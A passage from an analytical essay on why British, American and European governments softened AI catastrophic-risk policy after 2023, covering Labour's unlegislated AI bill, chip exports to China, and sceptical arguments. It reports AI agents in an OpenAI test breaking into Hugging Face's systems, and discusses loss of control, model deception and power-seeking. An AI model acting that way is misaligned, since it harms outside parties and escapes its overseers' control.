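She may have had less to retreat from than the quotation suggests. She presented the sentence as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and gave no estimate of her own. Her "number one priority" for AI was to make it human-centric, transparent and responsible, rather than to prevent extinction. In the same speech she called the EU's AI Act "pro-innovation" and promised proposals towards cutting companies' reporting obligations by a quarter. An annual address also calls for different language from an investment announcement. She seems to have repeated a striking sentence while it was in the news, so her case supports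 the attention theory more than this one.

Emmanuel Macron, who was president of France throughout, had never made frontier risk a cause, so he had little to retract in Paris. His case is evidence that a government could join the 2023 turn without much conviction from its leader.

Scientists and civil servants are a better test than either leader, because many of them kept their jobs when governments changed. Rachovitsa reports that NIST told scientists working with the renamed American centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. In Britain, the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material. Scientists learn nothing new about the risk from being told to delete a phrase, so the instruction is no reason to think that their own estimates fell.

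Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments had set up in 2024, but the other members rejected the proposal. The director of South Korea's institute said of the dispute, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear." Britain still helped lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises, but the United States took part in neither.

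### Labour's promised law

The change of party alone should have made British policy stricter, because Labour had asked for more regulation than Sunak offered. Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman at the time of the Bletchley summit, wanted binding requirements on the companies. According to Ritchie and colleagues, he called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public of risks that "could end our way of life" and then declined to hurry. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

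Ministers began to soften the promise within weeks of the manifesto. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, they said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, thought this wording left the party's overall approach unclear. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article from the spring of 2026, neither a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 nor a consultation the government had signalled for late 2025 appeared. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included bills on cybersecurity, health data and digital identity but none on AI itself (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

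Turnover can't explain this, because Keir Starmer led Labour from the manifesto to the second King's Speech, and Kyle was technology secretary when the draft bill failed to appear. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. Kyle pointed out that some of these firms spent more on innovation than the whole British state, and said ministers should approach them with "a bit of sense of humility".

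A defender of the turnover view might answer that Labour had never believed in the danger. Opposition parties often demand action because it embarrasses the government. Kyle's jibe was about Sunak's inconsistency and didn't commit Kyle to any view of how large the risk was. The manifesto promised "safe development", which could mean almost anything.

This view is not persuasive, because Kyle still raised loss of control with Parliament after taking office. He did so in the month of the renaming, when he had no bill to promote and was courting the companies. He most likely thought the danger was real but ranked it below other things.

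Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, a change of leader within Labour that gave the government a chance to revive the promise. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in August that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill from Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills rarely become law, and this one had little chance without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

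On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He proposed to use a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that amendments would help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, partly through reports of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the plans for containing "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also said that the duty to report might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack.

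Burnham sounded much more alarmed in his own statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He said AI was moving towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and called this "a dangerous tipping point". He asked the companies to be transparent, offered them independent tests by the AI Security Institute, and proposed an international agreement for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain would chair in 2027. He promised to pass the cybersecurity bill but did not announce the law on developers of the most powerful models that his party had promised more than two years earlier.

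Ministers in three successive governments have now described the danger and declined to legislate, so the bill's postponement is poor evidence that Labour's ministers thought the danger small. If the lack of a bill showed how worried ministers were, Burnham would have been no more worried in November 2026 than Starmer was in 2025, which is hard to accept given Burnham's speech.

### Beliefs that outlast the people who hold them

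The turnover view rests on the assumption that belief in the risk belonged to particular people and left with them. But a belief can also become part of how an institution works. Suppose an official who has never thought about floods joins a ministry responsible for them. In her first week she gets a briefing on floods, finds them in a list of national risks, and meets a colleague whose whole job is flood defence. She will plan for floods without anyone having to persuade her, and so will her successor, even after everyone who remembers the last flood has retired.

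Permanent staff brief each new minister. If the briefings for ministers under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham all contained much the same paragraph on loss of control, that would be good evidence of a settled belief among those staff, but such papers usually stay confidential.

Risk registers, the official lists of emergencies a country might face, are more precise. They typically estimate how likely each emergency is and how much harm it would do. A lower score for an AI catastrophe in 2025 would be direct evidence that officials had changed their minds. If ministers changed their speeches but the score stayed the same, the government would have changed its language but not its assessment of the risk. Registers can also mislead, since an entry may remain only because nobody got around to deleting it.

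There is fairly good evidence that Britain still has officials in permanent posts whose job is to think about the danger, even when ministers do not. The AI Security Institute still lists "autonomous systems" among its areas of work, and defines the risk as misuse that escalates out of control or harmful action "without meaningful human oversight". Its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. That suggests the security services had taken up the subject, and they do not usually change much with an election.

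Other posts and arrangements depend on whoever is prime minister, and a successor could quickly undo them. One was Jade Leung's second job, as Starmer's AI adviser. 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) put her in charge of preparing for the effects of "transformative AI" as well as unlocking its benefits, and had her report directly to Starmer. Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In November he created a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

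Burnham, the second Labour prime minister after Sunak, is a useful case because he was mayor of Greater Manchester in 2023 and had no part in the turn. When he warned MPs about losing control of AI, he was passing on a judgement from the staff of the institute, which Sunak had founded under a different name. De Zoete and Burnikell, signing as directors, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), as quoted by The Straits Times, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

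Burnham had sources besides the institute. Two days before he spoke to MPs, he had called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had both met Sunak in May 2023. He also told the committee it was "unbelievable" how fast the salience of AI had grown since July, as one would expect from the attention theory. But Burnham could consult a team of government testers, which Sunak did not have when he met the companies.

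The American centre, poorly funded from the start, was much less able to sustain such a belief, and the legal duty on developers had rested on a single order. So little of the 2023 turn was built into the American state that replacing the top officials was enough to remove most of it.

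## Third view: officials kept the belief but put competition first

On this view, officials in 2024 and 2025 still thought AI might cause a catastrophe. They dropped rules because they had come to think that slowing down would be worse.

This view would explain why a Labour government in Britain and a Republican one in the United States retreated within weeks of each other, since both wanted the investment and advantage that AI seemed to offer. It would also explain why both kept testing models, which costs little, but avoided potentially expensive legal duties on developers.

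### Why delay began to look expensive

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. He blamed much of Europe's slow growth on its weakness in new technology, complained of around 100 EU laws on the sector, and called for at least €750 billion a year in extra investment. Ursula von der Leyen had announced the report in the same 2023 speech in which she read out the extinction statement, so she was already worried about growth at the height of the alarm. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed AI liability law, which would have helped people harmed by AI to sue and had little to do with catastrophe.

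Britain's Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote for it, on 13 January 2025 and said it would take forward all 50 of his recommendations. He wanted zones where developers could build data centres faster, twenty times as much public computing power for AI by 2030, and yearly reports from regulators on how they had helped AI grow. He called Britain's light regulation a strength worth preserving, but also recommended that ministers keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it.

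A week later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests and that anyone could download. On 27 January Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Vance later told the conservative radio host Glenn Beck that "six months is a lifetime" in AI, and that America was ahead of China but nobody who claimed it was far ahead should be believed.

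DeepSeek's R1 caused neither Trump's revocation of Biden's order nor Clifford's plan. Trump had long promised to revoke the order and did so the day R1 appeared, a week after Clifford's plan came out. R1 may have hardened the American tone in Paris, and it probably made new rules harder to argue for.

People also drew opposite lessons from R1. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites it as a sign that American export controls do not stop Chinese developers, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the controls allowed. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has called those controls China's biggest constraint in AI, as Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*.

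### A worked example

Suppose an official backs a rule only if the harm she expects it to prevent exceeds what she expects it to cost:

p × L × r > C + q × D

Here p is her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss if it happens, and r is the share of the risk that the rule removes. C is the direct cost of the rule, q is the chance that the rule makes the country lose its lead in AI, and D is the value of that lead.

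Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.01, L is 10,000 and r is 0.2, so the benefit is 20. Let C be 5 and D be 200. If the official thinks the rule has a 5 per cent chance (q) of forfeiting the lead, the cost is 15 and she backs it. Then a rival releases an impressive model, and she raises q to 20 per cent. The cost is now 45 and she opposes the rule, though she thinks AI is exactly as dangerous as before. The cost exceeds the benefit once q passes 7.5 per cent, so a rise of just over 2.5 percentage points would have been enough to change her position.

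| Believed chance of catastrophe (p) | Benefit of the rule | Cost 15 (q = 0.05) | Cost 45 (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.4 | Opposes | Opposes |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | Backs | Opposes |
| 1 in 50 | 40 | Backs | Opposes |
| 1 in 20 | 100 | Backs | Backs |

The hypothetical minister who puts the risk at one in fifty votes the same way as her colleague who puts it at one in five thousand. But they would still disagree about measures that don't threaten the lead. Suppose voluntary testing costs 2, removes a twentieth of the risk and slows nobody down. That reduction is worth 10 to her and 0.1 to him, so she would support the testing and he would not.

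A close rival can also lower r. An American rule does not bind a Chinese company, so if Chinese developers could cause the catastrophe too, the rule removes a smaller share of the risk.

The argument fails for an official who is frightened enough. If she counts the loss of all future generations and sets L at a million, the benefit is 2,000 and she won't change her mind whatever the value of q. The argument works for people who think a catastrophe would be unlikely and terrible but still comparable to other losses, which is roughly how Sunak sounded in 2023.

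It also needs a rule that could plausibly make a country lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. This estimate measures something different from q, but it suggests that q is low. If q is 0.02, the expected loss is 9 and the rule passes. A duty as light as Biden's reporting rule seems very unlikely to decide a contest between superpowers. An official could reasonably fear that the first rule makes heavier ones more likely, but that is a reason to oppose the heavier ones.

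### Vance on a pause

Vance came close to stating this view in a May 2025 podcast interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, though in March he had told an industry audience that "we shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence". He told Douthat he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China race to build superintelligence, and in one of the two endings the AI kills almost everyone.

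According to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He argued that there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine was invented, and expected truck drivers to work better hours. He was more worried about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots designed to keep them talking. He also thought there could "very soon" be "no cybersecurity", with AI making bank accounts unsafe and disrupting communications in space, and said he was "worried about this stuff".

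Douthat then asked whether the American government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He thought the government was poorly equipped to give moral leadership on AI and hoped that Pope Leo XIV would provide it. (A year later he called the pope's encyclical, which warned about unchecked AI, "very profound", as Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026) reports.)

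Vance did not dismiss the scenario as silly. The only reason he gave for doubting a pause was China, which in the worked example corresponds to a high q and has no bearing on p. But he gave no estimate of the danger, and he worried mostly about loneliness and crime rather than loss of control. The interview shows that a senior official could reason this way in 2025. But Vance had no part in the 2023 turn, so Peter Kyle's statement to Parliament on loss of control is better evidence that officials kept an earlier belief.

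### The sale of H200 chips

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The decision counts against the view that fear of losing to China ruled American policy. According to McGuire, the policy since 2022 had been to restrict such sales to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the best AI chip China could then legally import. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned from sale to China.

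The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change formal in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau would now judge licences for these exports case by case, rather than presume that it would refuse them. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that an independent American laboratory had to test the chips first.

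The administration argued that selling chips was a way of competing. Reuters' source said officials feared that a total ban would help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, so they chose a compromise between a ban and selling Blackwell. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, backed challenging Huawei in its home market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China Rejecting Nvidia's H200 Chips* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported that Trump thought the security risk was lower because Huawei already sold systems of comparable performance. A White House spokesman quoted in Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* spoke of "the dominance of the American tech stack". In this argument, the lead is a share of the world market for AI hardware, and refusing to sell would forfeit it.

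McGuire disputes the facts behind it. He writes that the H200 is better than any chip Huawei plans to make for at least two years, and that Huawei cannot make many chips. Both sides may be right about performance, because Huawei can build a strong system by linking a lot of weaker chips. But that takes more chips, so its shortage matters more. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in a year, which should have alarmed an official who feared that Chinese AI might enslave Americans.

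The rival explanation is that commercial interest prevailed. Lau and colleagues recount that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the decision. In his announcement, Trump promised to protect national security, but he also promised benefits for jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and complained that Biden had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products (Trump (2025), in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post*). Gupta and Reddie argue that Washington had never defined which uses of AI the controls were meant to prevent. Officials could therefore relax the controls without having to show that a particular danger had shrunk, and the debate became a negotiation over business interests.

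The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the same day that it had broken up a smuggling ring and seized more than $50 million worth of advanced chips. In the announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the chief prosecutor called such chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". CyberScoop pointed out that Trump was about to let Nvidia sell the same model of chip, the H200.

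Diplomacy may also have played a part. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) linked the decision to Trump's wish for steadier relations with Xi Jinping. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations thought officials who wanted a softer line on China were winning an argument inside the administration.

Little came of the permission at first. Within days Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips". Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. The lack of shipments reflects what Beijing and Nvidia did afterwards, and doesn't change what Trump was willing to sell.

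Commercial interest seems the better explanation because it covers both decisions. American technology companies stood to gain from lighter rules at home and from sales to China. But the two decisions were almost eleven months apart, and Vance may have feared China more than Trump or Sacks did. A broader version of the third view, in which officials put growth and investment first, is consistent with the H200 decision. It also fits Britain and the EU better, since neither had a lead over China to lose.

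### Pausing alone and pausing together

Vance objected to pausing without China. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, what a state should do can depend on whether it would be pausing alone or together with others.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each does better to pause even if the other races. Between the thresholds, each prefers to pause if the other will and to race if it won't. The paper calls this region Trust, and Vance's answer to Douthat would fit there. With more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

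The official in the worked example thinks a catastrophe would be fifty times as bad as losing the lead, so in this model she would pause regardless of what the rival did. She opposes the rule in the example because it would remove only a fifth of a 1 per cent risk, whereas a pause in the model removes the entire 15 per cent risk that a state's own AI would pose if the state raced. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how large officials think the danger is and how much of it they can remove.

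Roussel and colleagues think governments have been taking the danger more seriously since 2023, and cite Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes. They don't mention that Trump revoked the order, so this part of their argument is weak.

Rivals have shown limited restraint before. Siddiqui and colleagues point to American and Soviet cooperation to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, and to a US-Chinese agreement to keep AI from controlling decisions on nuclear weapons. They compared 44 American and Chinese documents on AI, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy.

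Officials who feared both an AI catastrophe and a Chinese victory had good reason to explore an agreement with China, since it could reduce the risk of catastrophe without making a Chinese victory more likely. They might have held back because they expected China to cheat and had no reliable way to check. But Trump did not agree to a formal dialogue with China on AI until September 2026, which is some evidence that fear of catastrophe had little influence on his decisions in 2025.

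## Fourth view: the 2023 alarm was an error that governments corrected

Officials who showed little fear of an AI catastrophe in 2025 may have thought the fear was unfounded, and the fourth view holds that they were right. Ministers in 2023 sincerely believed that frontier AI might kill people on a vast scale, but they based this belief on open letters, thought experiments and a few months' experience of startling chatbots. By early 2025 they had seen more of the technology and corrected their overestimate of the risk.

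Governments have overreacted to new software before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that American officials once feared encryption would let criminals evade the police. The officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Criminals do use it, so the danger was real, but the officials gave it too much weight relative to the benefits.

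### Who called the retreat a correction

On the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which described Biden's policy as "fundamentally fear-based" and the change under Trump as a "course-correction". But the fears it quoted from Biden's documents were about algorithms that are "unsafe, ineffective, or biased" and threaten people's rights, not about human extinction. It cited no new evidence about the size of any catastrophic risk. It argued that too much caution had ruined Europe's technology industry and would hand the future to China.

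Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". He cited the renaming of the British institute as a sign that other countries agreed. A week earlier, Peter Kyle had told Parliament that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security were rising.

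David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, came closest to claiming that events had refuted the fear. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" ("doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects an AI catastrophe). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post. Sacks said doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become superintelligent. He argued that, instead, five American companies had models of similar ability that kept overtaking each other, and free models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. He added that AI systems still could not set their own goals, and that people had to prompt them and check their work.

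This is a proper argument from evidence, and Sacks hedged it by writing that "this could change", but it justifies only a modest revision. Suppose an official put the chance of a take-off at 10 per cent. She also thought rival models had a 90 per cent chance of being level at this stage if no take-off was coming, and a 50 per cent chance if one was. When she sees them level, she should lower her estimate from 10 per cent to about 6. If she thinks rivals are just as likely to be level before a take-off as they are without one, she should not lower it at all.

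The fear that a model could help terrorists make a weapon doesn't depend on one company winning, so the evidence has no bearing on that either. That danger is greater in a world with many capable models, some of them free to download. Sacks was also writing almost seven months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so the models he described can't have been the reason for the revocation.

In the autumn Sacks began questioning the motives of people who raise the alarm. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the company. The following month he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). As with Vance's remarks on incumbents, the charge could be true even if the danger is large.

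### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor made a much more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the essay is less dismissive than its title sounds. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

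They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people using those products, and think each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show the benefits of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because learning by trial and error would have caused crashes. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. If powerful AI spreads this slowly, governments will have time to notice problems and fix them.

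On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model that refuses every harmful request, because the harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. They would rather rely on email filters and secure browsers. They write that "the risk of bioweapons is real", but they would address it by controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether a terrorist learned from a chatbot or a website.

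They call loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations settled whether it would. By contrast, no amount of observation now can tell us whether a nuclear war will happen. They doubt that a badly behaved AI would ever gain much power, because organisations would first try it in small jobs. They would not give a bigger job to a robot that robbed a shop when sent to buy paperclips, for example. They treat deception by models as an important engineering problem that safety tests already cover.

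*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects to creating a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. The objection seems right, and the asteroid YR4 helps to show why. Astronomers kept watching it until they knew whether it was a threat, even though the risk might have turned out to be zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to keep monitoring AI too. They recommend more research on AI risks, early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. Biden's reporting duty was close to what they had in mind, so their essay does little to justify revoking it. They also think bias, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. Yet Kyle took bias out of his institute's remit, and Trump dropped Biden's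 provisions on civil rights. These decisions fit poorly with the claim that the two governments were correcting the error Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Is the danger small, or less important?

Many critics of the 2023 alarm argued both that the risk was small and that the idea distracted people from more important things. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made both claims to *El País* in April 2024, calling it "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would destroy humanity. An official who accepted only the second claim would change her priorities without lowering her estimate of the risk.

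*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the interview and sets out the distraction argument step by step. The argument's premises are that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns politicians' attention to future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk increases investment, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that governments had been discussing the wrong subject.

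In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges the argument for the danger itself, which is that advanced AI would seek power, and might take it from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. He points out that money is useful for many of his goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would disempower everyone to get it, and he finds that the leading arguments do not show this.

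Thorstad's paper appeared too late for any minister to have read it in 2025, but sceptics had been raising similar doubts for years. If he is right, a main reason for fearing loss of control is weaker than it looked in 2023. That would justify a lower estimate of that risk, though one failed argument doesn't prove the risk is negligible. His paper also doesn't address the danger of biological weapons.

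### The evidence in early 2025

Three developments could have led a reasonable official to think again: no catastrophe had happened, scientists still disagreed about whether chatbots gave real help with biological weapons, and capable open models had spread quickly. The British government's 2023 forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is a good way to judge how surprising these developments were. The government published it shortly before the Bletchley summit, drawing partly on intelligence assessments.

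Officials wrote there that generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" by 2025. They expected fraud and cyber-attacks to be the most serious problems, and thought AI was "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by then, which they defined as a chance of 25 to 35 per cent. They also warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people using AI. The absence of a catastrophe by 2025 gave no reason for relief to anyone who had accepted this forecast.

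The dispute over weapons was about how much a chatbot adds to what a determined person can find online. The obvious way to settle it is to give one group of novices a chatbot and another only the internet, then compare how far each gets in the laboratory. Without a clear answer, an official might have lowered their estimate of the risk slightly. But the 2023 forecast had already allowed for the sceptics' main point, that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and it noted that these barriers had been falling.

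Progress in open models came closest to being a surprise. The same officials thought it "highly unlikely", a 10 to 20 per cent chance, that open models would be more capable than the best commercial ones by 2025. DeepSeek's R1 only roughly matched OpenAI's o1, so the forecast held, but the gap had become small. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that governments cannot limit powerful AI to a few actors, and that trying to would concentrate the market and leave society more fragile. This is a good reason to expect less from restrictions, but not to think misuse less likely, since developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can download.

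Meanwhile, official testers were reporting that AI was becoming more capable. Just before the Paris summit, Kyle sent MPs the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, written by 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio. He praised its progress towards a consensus on the risks, and within weeks he sent his letter on the "clear upward trend". By December, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described an "extraordinary pace of development", with AI matching or passing human experts in more and more fields.

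A sceptic can answer that a model can be capable in tests without being dangerous in the real world. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but it could not do a lawyer's job. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted this distinction and said the December report was not an assessment of real-world risks. The tests therefore don't prove that the danger had grown, though they gave officials no reason to think it had shrunk.

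### Did any government publish a lower estimate?

The astronomers who tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 published an impact probability, then lowered it and cited their new observations. A government that had learned something about AI could have explained its change of position in the same way, whereas one that had merely lost interest would stop mentioning the subject.

Trump's orders, Vance's speech and Howard Lutnick's remarks on the American institute announced the retreat without giving any estimate of catastrophic risk, and Trump's AI Action Plan included a warning about new national security risks from the most powerful models. The British government updated the web page of its 2023 forecast in April 2025, two months after it renamed its AI Safety Institute. The page still describes the total risk as "significant", though the update may have been only technical.

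A House of Lords committee came closer to publishing a correction in February 2024. It judged that fears for human existence were exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, and said the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). But the committee was part of Parliament and did not speak for the government, and that same month Sunak's ministers wrote that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems.

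Later official statements did not lower the estimate either. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the AI Security Institute's work when answering a parliamentary question in February 2026 about how adequate the government's modelling of frontier AI risk was. The second international safety report, which more than 30 countries supported, found growing concern about biological weapons and cyber-attacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

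A lower estimate may still exist in a classified paper, a national risk register, or an assessment by an American or European agency. Governments rarely announce that they were wrong, and the United States had published no probability in 2023 that it could later reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities have no sound basis, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model to calculate from. An official who agreed with them might have stopped using the estimate instead of lowering it. Even so, she could have explained why, and the officials who led the retreat did not.

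### After the events of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan, the most careful proponents of this view, became more worried about cyber-attacks in 2026. In 2025 they had written that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. In their second essay, written while Trump's June order on testing was still a rumour, they accept that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance" and put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. They also point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI, so their argument about slow adoption offers little reassurance here.

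They still oppose heavy restrictions, because they think open models are only months behind the best closed ones and a ban would gain only those few months. They want governments to concentrate on stronger defences, such as paying experts to find flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA, and they complain that the American government has been slow to build them. Washington had therefore followed their advice against restrictions without making enough progress on the defences that advice depended on.

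That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This partly fits their account, since the agents misbehaved in a test rather than while running a power grid. But they had expected early trials to catch bad behaviour before it could do serious harm, and this trial harmed an outside company. Other parts of their account have held up well, including their expectation that AI would affect jobs slowly, and there has still been no catastrophe.

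Sacks continued his criticism in August 2026, saying that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The remark does not show what Sacks then believed about the risk, because someone can dislike licensing and still think AI is dangerous.

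None of this makes it unreasonable to have doubted the danger in February 2025, because a judgement should be assessed on the evidence available at the time. An official who had studied the arguments about take-off and power-seeking, found them weak and lowered her estimate of the risk could defend her doubts on those grounds. That defence is harder for Britain's ministers to make, because they had about a year of their own government's tests to consult, and those tests gave them more reason for concern than they had had in 2023.

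## Fifth view: governments followed the AI developers

The fifth view is that governments changed how they talked about AI risk because the leading developers did. In 2023, when governments spoke of catastrophe, the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of it and asking for regulation. By 2025 several of those companies wanted less regulation, and governments had stopped talking about catastrophe. On this view, few ministers could judge for themselves what a new model might do, so they relied on the people who built the models to tell them how dangerous the models were.

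The view fits Britain in 2023 well, because Rishi Sunak took up the idea of a summit from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act. By 2025 the same companies needed power stations, chips and enormous investment. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Trump had revoked Biden's order the day before.

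On this view, the officials of 2023 could have sincerely believed that frontier AI was dangerous. But they relied on AI developers' judgment and hadn't examined the evidence themselves, so they couldn't easily keep believing it once the developers stopped mentioning the danger.

### What Altman asked for in 2023

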